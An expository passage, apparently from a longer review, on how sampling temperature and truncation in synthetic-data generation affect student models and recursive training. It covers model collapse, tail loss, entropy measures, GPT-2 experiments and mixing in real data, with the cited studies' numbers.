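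Research on selecting real examples suggests a similar pattern. Dang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and others, which found that easy examples are worth keeping when data is scarce, but hard ones become more valuable when data is abundant and the easy ones are redundant. However, unusual examples generated at a high temperature are often wrong, unlike hard examples in a human-made dataset.

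*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) varied both the number of samples and the temperature, using Microsoft's Phi-4 as the generator. It measured the distance between the generated text and the private real text with FID, a measure used for images. FID improved with more samples at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. Raising the temperature improved it slightly, mostly when there were few samples, whereas the argument about near-copies implies that it should help mostly when there are many.

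That result is inconclusive because FID measures distance from real data, not a student's performance. A small set can look closer to real text if its examples are spread out, even if some are mislabeled. FID also tends to be higher for smaller samples from the same distribution, so part of the apparent benefit of size comes from this bias. Phi-4's output seems to respond little to temperature, and a generator with a less peaked output distribution might behave differently.

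### One attempt or several

The best temperature also depends on how people will use the student. *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning* (2026) tested synthetic programming data generated at five temperatures. The scores below show how often the model trained on each set solved a problem in one attempt and at least once in ten attempts.

| Sampling temperature | One attempt | Ten attempts |
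|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.4 | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| 0.6 | 15.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% | 29.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.5% | 29.3% |

The single-attempt score hardly changed, while the ten-attempt score rose by about 5 points as the temperature increased from 0.2 to 0.6, then levelled off. A developer who measured only single attempts would have seen no reason to raise the temperature above 0.2. The more varied training data is the better choice if users can run several programs and keep one that works.

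## What happens when models are trained on generated data repeatedly

A student trained on generated data may later generate the data for the next student. Researchers call this recursive training when it continues for several generations. A developer may do it on purpose, by repeatedly training a model on its own answers, or by accident, because text collected from the web now includes the output of earlier models. A temperature effect that hardly matters in one round can become large after several.

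Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting decline model collapse in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. In their account, a model first loses rare outputs, and after many generations its output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. They attributed this to two kinds of error. A finite sample misses some rare outputs, and an imperfect model gives some probability to outputs that never occur in real data. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) note in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* that Shumailov's language-model experiments used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. The best-known demonstration of collapse is therefore weak evidence about what happens when text is generated by random sampling.

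### Repeated tempering

Suppose that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, with unlimited samples, perfect learning and no truncation. The temperatures of successive rounds then multiply, as training and test temperatures do in self-distillation, so n rounds at temperature T give

p_n(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T^n)

Nine rounds at T = 1.1 therefore act like one round at T = 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, and nine rounds at T = 0.9 act like one at about 0.39. In the four-token example, nine rounds at T = 0.9 raise the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.96 and almost eliminate D. Nine rounds at T = 1.1 lower A to 0.45 and raise D from 0.02 to 0.10.

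The tail grows even faster. In the earlier example of a near-certain choice, the expected token starts at 99.5%. One round at temperature 1.1 lowers its probability to 98%, which few people would notice, but nine rounds lower it to 2%.

Only T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged in this ideal case. Sampling at T = 1.01 is harmless for nine rounds, but a hundred rounds have the same effect as one round at T = 2.7.

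### Finite samples lose rare items

Real datasets are finite, so rare items can disappear even at T = 1. Suppose each round draws 100 restaurant reviews, 2% of them about billing errors on average, and the next model copies the proportions in that set. The first set has a 13% chance of containing no reviews about billing errors. If that happens, no later model can generate one. By the ninth round, the chance that the topic has disappeared is about two in three.

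Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analyzed this process for the choice of the next token in a given context. If each generation trains on n samples from the one before, the expected chance that two random draws match after m rounds is

S_m = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m (1 − S_0)

where S_0 is the chance at the start. For the four restaurant topics, S_0 is 0.54. With 100 reviews per round, it rises to 0.58 after nine rounds and 0.83 after a hundred.

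Eventually only one topic remains. Seddik and colleagues proved that this total collapse is certain when all the training data is synthetic. They also proved that each topic's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so billing errors would be the only remaining topic in 2% of runs. In their simulations, the time to total collapse grew roughly in proportion to the dataset size n, so larger datasets delay collapse but do not prevent it.

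Their model learns by counting, so an item missing from its training data gets a probability of exactly zero. A neural network gives every token some probability and can generalize from similar examples to unseen text. It may therefore keep rare items for more generations, but it also makes mistakes that a counting model would not.

### Where repeated tempering ends

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, studied a different arrangement, in which the generated examples join the existing data and replace nothing. Let θ be the share of each possible output in a dataset of k examples, and let τ(θ) be the same shares after tempering. When the model generates one more example, the shares change on average by

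(τ(θ) − θ) / (k + 1)

At T = 1, the average change is zero. The shares still vary at random, but the changes shrink as the dataset grows, so the total drift is limited, and a larger original dataset makes it smaller. This result holds only if the model's training errors average out, and Marchi and colleagues warn that even a small consistent error can undo it.

At any other fixed temperature, the original information eventually disappears if the model learns accurately. Below 1, a single output almost always comes to dominate. Above 1, the model produces some outputs almost never and all the others about equally often, which is the "heat death" in the paper's title. Adding a small amount of fresh data in each round only lets the process settle a little further from complete collapse, so a developer who wants to preserve the original distribution needs a larger share of fresh data.

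The proofs cover only the limit and do not give the number of rounds needed to get close to it. With a growing dataset, that number can be very large, because each new example has less effect than the one before.

### What a missing tail costs

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, calculated how a missing tail affects a student's error. They assumed that real data follows a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the item with rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. If the generator produces only the k most common items, a simple student that memorizes N examples has an error on real data of about

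N^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

up to constant factors. More generated data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the error levels off at about 0.03 once the student has around 32,000 examples.

Truncation such as top-p sampling directly removes the tail of the distribution. A finite training set has a similar effect, because the generator never learned the items it did not see. In recursive training, each generation adds another error term of the same size, so the total error grows linearly with the number of generations.

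Temperature changes the steepness of the power law without removing any item. At temperature T, the exponent β becomes β/T. If β is 1.5, the item with rank 100 is one thousandth as common as the top item. After nine ideal rounds at T = 0.9, it would be about one 55-millionth as common, effectively missing from any realistic sample. Dohmatob and colleagues write in one place that temperatures above 1 narrow the tail, but by their own formula, temperatures below 1 do.

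They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text and then on its own continuations over several generations, with T = 0.9 and a top-p of 0.9. The first generated dataset was still useful, though less so than real text, and the second was much less useful. Both sampling settings narrow the output, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the decline.

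### GPT-2 over nine generations

Srivastava ran the most detailed test of temperature in recursive training. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 generated text from prompts taken from real books and was then trained on that text. This process was repeated for nine generations. The study covered 20 combinations of temperature and top-p, with five runs each.

Srivastava measured every model on text sampled at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.95, whatever setting had produced its training data, so that differences in sampling settings would not affect the comparison. The study also tracked each model's perplexity on *Persuasion*, a Jane Austen novel kept out of training.

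The measures of variety all belong to the family of Rényi entropies, which differ in how much weight they give to common words. The number of word types, meaning different words, is at one end of the family and counts a word used once as much as "the". Ordinary (Shannon) entropy gives common words more weight, and collision entropy gives them more still. Min-entropy, at the other end, depends only on the share of the most common word. A higher value on each measure means more variety of the kind it measures.

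These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose four words have shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 before training and 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0 after it. The number of word types falls from four to three, but the text uses the remaining words more evenly, so collision entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.40 bits and min-entropy from 0.51 to 1 bit.

The table shows the changes after nine generations without truncation, measured on texts of about 48,000 to 70,000 words. The last column gives the final perplexity on the novel divided by its starting value.

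| Training temperature | Word types | Collision entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 | −0.59 | 11.6 × |
| 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8 × |
| 1 | −43% | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8 × |
| 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1 × |
| 1.25 | +172% | +6.62 | +6.66 | 45.0 × |
| 1.5 | +248% | +7.25 | +7.37 | 109.8 × |

T = 1 did the least damage of these six temperatures, as expected from the ideal case, but the model still became much worse at predicting real text. The final perplexity was roughly twice as high at T = 0.9 and T = 1.1 as at T = 1.

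With finer steps around T = 1, Srivastava estimated the temperature at which each measure turned from a loss to a gain:

| Measure | Turning point |
|---|---|
| Min-entropy | 0.927 |
| Collision entropy | 0.962 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.997 |
| Number of word types | 1.035 |

In the ideal case, every entropy measure would switch from falling to rising at a temperature of exactly 1, and the number of possible words would never change. Real models probably differ partly because samples are finite. Each round loses rare words, and a temperature slightly above 1 is needed to make up for them. In a simulation that alternated tempering, drawing 13,000 words and refitting, min-entropy also switched first and the number of word types last. Srivastava does not claim to have explained the exact order in real models.

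Untruncated sampling at T = 1 falls between the turning points. In the first 13,000 words of each text, the ninth generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the starting model, yet its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher. In the longer texts, "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words. The model had lost rare words and also used the most common ones less often.

The turning points depend on the model and the fine-tuning method. In OLMo-2, a larger model, and in German GPT-2, min-entropy also turned at a lower temperature than the number of word types, but the turning points differed from GPT-2's. With a lightweight fine-tuning method, GPT-2's turning points were all below 1, so every measure increased at T = 1.

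At high temperatures, the output approached random tokens. When a Chinese model was trained on text sampled at T = 1.5 with a top-p of 0.95, the share of Chinese characters in its text fell from 84% at the start to 5% by the second generation and 0.05% by the ninth, with fragments of Latin-script words replacing them. Only 51 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary contain a whole Chinese character, because the model normally builds them from several tokens. Random tokens would therefore produce almost no Chinese, much as the heat-death result predicts.

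Truncation changed which temperature did the least damage. With a top-p of 0.95, the best of the eight temperatures tested was 1.0625, where perplexity rose from 50 to 306, compared with 437 at T = 1 and 999 at T = 1.25. With a top-p of 0.8, the best of four was 1.25. A little extra randomness seems to have made up for part of what truncation removed. Raising the temperature did not help with a top-p of 0.6, where T = 1 was the best of three.

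### Why one diversity score cannot diagnose decline

Whether diversity rose or fell at T = 1 depended on the measure and the length of the sample. Collision entropy rose, while the number of word types fell in longer texts because the model had lost rare words. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth generation had more word types than the starting model because it repeated common words less often.

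Some standard scores did not reflect the decline. At T = 1, the shares of distinct two-word and three-word sequences barely changed, while perplexity on the novel almost quadrupled.

A smaller loss of entropy does not necessarily mean that a model has recovered. With a top-p of 0.6, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but final perplexity rose from 11.6 to 37.3 times its starting value. With a top-p of 0.8, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.09 also reduced the entropy loss, and perplexity improved in four of the five runs.

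A change in diversity does not necessarily mean that a model is getting worse. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 on human text, the number of word types fell and min-entropy rose, just as in recursive training at T = 1, but perplexity on the novel improved to 0.6 times its starting value as the model adapted to the style of the books.

Srivastava therefore recommends reporting several entropy measures at a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality because it depends on the reference text. For another small model, Pythia-160m, the choice of reference book changed which runs counted as degraded.

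### Comparing decoding methods

Drayson and colleagues compared six ways of generating the training data over nine generations, using GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2 (360 million parameters). They gave the model the first 256 tokens of each Wikipedia passage and had it write the next 256. The next generation trained only on those continuations. The table gives each model's final perplexity on real Wikipedia text and a diversity score that falls when a text repeats its own word sequences. Human text had a diversity score of 89.

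| Decoding | GPT-2: perplexity | GPT-2: diversity | SmolLM2: perplexity | SmolLM2: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recursive training | about 29 | varies | about 13 | varies |
| Greedy | 82.7 | 1 | 90.2 | 3 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 11 | 88.9 | 3 |
| T = 0.9 | 44.6 | 25 | 23.7 | 24 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48.4 | 70 | 19.0 | 57 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 49.0 | 87 | 21.8 | 47 |
| T = 1, no truncation | 58.6 | 100 | 14.8 | 92 |

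The two methods without random sampling did much more damage than the others. Among the random methods, plain sampling at T = 1 was by far the best for SmolLM2 but the worst for GPT-2, whose text ended up diverse but incoherent. GPT-2's MAUVE score, which compares generated text with human text, fell from 90 to 7. SmolLM2's tail of unlikely tokens may be cleaner, so that sampling from the full distribution introduces fewer errors, but the study did not test this.

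GPT-2 had the lowest final perplexity at T = 0.9, but its diversity score fell from 88 to 25. Its MAUVE score was 23, compared with 70 for top-k sampling. A developer's choice of method would depend on which metric mattered more. The experiment did not test temperatures above 1.

The GPT-2 result conflicts with Srivastava's, where truncation made the models worse. In Srivastava's ten comparisons across several models and languages, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 when the training sampler used a top-p of 0.8, and by a factor of at most 4.7 without truncation. Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned the original pre-trained model in each generation, whereas Srivastava kept training the previous generation's model. Restarting from the original model limits how much the loss of rare words can build up, so errors from the tail could be the larger problem. Drayson and colleagues also used a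 top-p of 0.95, which removes less of the tail than 0.8 does.

### Several models learning from one another

Models trained on web text learn from the output of many other models as well as their own. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125M, a small language model. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among the copies. In each of ten rounds, they pooled and shuffled all the text the group had generated and gave every model an equal share to train on.

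The main experiment used beam search. A single model did best at first but declined quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four models had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly because each model had little data, then improved.

Hodel and West repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2, always sampling from the 50 most likely tokens:

| Temperature | One model | Sixteen models |
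|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| 1 | Worse early, better later, slightly better overall | Almost no effect, or slightly worse |
| 2 | Worse early, better later, slightly better overall | Much worse |

The effects are measured against beam search, which did badly in the comparison by Drayson and colleagues, so a small improvement on it is a modest achievement. But the pattern makes sense, because a single model that trains on its own repetitive text may eventually benefit from some randomness, while models in a large group already get variety from one another, so a high temperature mostly adds errors.

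The number of models had a larger effect than temperature. However, using more models also gave each one less data, so each model in the group of 16 trained on only a sixteenth of the total. Training on less generated text could by itself slow the decline, but Hodel and West report further tests in which the amount of data did not fully explain the differences.

### Confidence changes more than knowledge

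Recursive training can change a model's confidence with little change to its factual knowledge. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 3,000 factual questions and train on its own answers, for five rounds. The "temperature" in the title means the model's overall confidence, not the sampling temperature, which was 1 throughout, with a top-p of 0.95.

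On 600 multiple-choice questions, accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%, averaged over three runs. The model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones also hardly changed overall, but its confidence rose. Sumit and colleagues first rescaled the starting model's confidence to match its accuracy. With the same rescaling, the final model's average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. Among the fifth of answers the model was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%.

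In theory, a model trained on exact samples of its own output at T = 1 has nothing to learn on average, as in a single round of self-distillation. The experiment differed from this case because it truncated the samples and trained on each answer twice. To separate the effects of these two changes, Sumit and colleagues measured how much of the entropy of the model's answers remained after each round.

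| Training on the model's own answers | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95, two passes | 79.5% |
| No truncation, two passes | 85.6% |
| Top-p 0.95, one pass | 94.4% |
| No truncation, one pass | 100.3% |

Repetition caused most of the loss, and truncation caused the rest. The last row comes from a single run, but it agrees with the theory. Truncation also reinforced itself. At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 95% in 73% of steps, so truncation left only that token to sample. After five rounds, this was true of 90% of steps. Truncation can therefore narrow the model in every round even at T = 1.

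Most of the change in overall confidence was reversible. Applying one suitable temperature to the final model's logits brought its confidence close to the best that a single adjustment could achieve, and finding that temperature required no labeled answers. This works only while the model retains the knowledge, and rescaling would not bring back words or topics that it has stopped producing. The model in this study wrote answers of at most 32 tokens for five rounds, so errors could build up much less than in the long continuations in Srivastava's experiments.

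### Mixing in or keeping real data

The main response to these results is that developers rarely train on generated data alone. Seddik and colleagues themselves call that an unlikely worst case. Developers can mix some real data into each round's training set, or keep the original dataset and add each round's output to it.

The table shows the results of applying both policies to the four-token example for nine rounds, assuming unlimited samples and perfect learning. In the "mixed" rows, 10% of each round's data is real. In the "kept" rows, each round adds as much data as the original dataset held.

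| Training data | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| T = 0.9, generated only | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| T = 0.9, mixed | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| T = 0.9, kept | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| T = 1.1, generated only | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| T = 1.1, mixed | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| T = 1.1, kept | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

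With mixing, if 10% of the data is always real, every item keeps at least a tenth of its share of the real data, however many rounds follow. Keeping the data from every round works better over nine rounds, because the ninth generated batch is only a tenth of the total. But it guarantees no minimum in the long run, because the real data becomes an ever smaller part of the total, and the result of Marchi and colleagues then applies.

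In experiments, modest amounts of real data consistently help a great deal. In Srivastava's study with a top-p of 0.95 and T = 1, final perplexity was 82 when 10% real text was mixed in and 437 without it, though the mixed runs also had more training steps, which may account for part of the difference. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 2% real text considerably reduced the decline in Llama 2.

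Their theory suggests that such a small share of real data helps only once the dataset is large enough. If a fraction π of the data is real, the student's error stays level until the dataset reaches about k^β/π examples, and then it starts to fall again. With the earlier values and 2% real data, that is about 1.6 million examples. The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer. When several answers are possible, as in ordinary text, training on the mixture leaves some error that more data cannot remove.

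Which real data a developer adds also matters. In the same theory, examples that begin just beyond the generator's cut-off restore normal progress, but examples from much further out in the tail leave a gap and bring almost no benefit.

The choice of sampler still mattered when the training data included human text. Drayson and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of human and generated text, and the models still got worse over successive generations. They then trained a detector to estimate which texts were machine-written and sampled those less often for training. For GPT-2 with plain sampling at T = 1, this lowered the final perplexity by 26% compared with training on the whole mixture. With top-k sampling, the improvement was only 4%, which suggests that the generated half had done less harm.

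With the detector, both models outperformed models trained only on the human text, so some of the generated text was useful. Adding output from earlier generations made little difference, whereas a 2024 study by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data greatly reduced collapse. The results may differ because Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow, while Drayson and colleagues limited its size.

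Mixing in real data can also make a model underconfident. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, accuracy stayed at 56.9%, but the model's average confidence ended 19 points below its accuracy on the same adjusted scale. Rescaling the logits corrected most of this gap too. A developer who mixes in real data should therefore recheck the model's confidence after each round, because a setting that suited the original model may no longer work.
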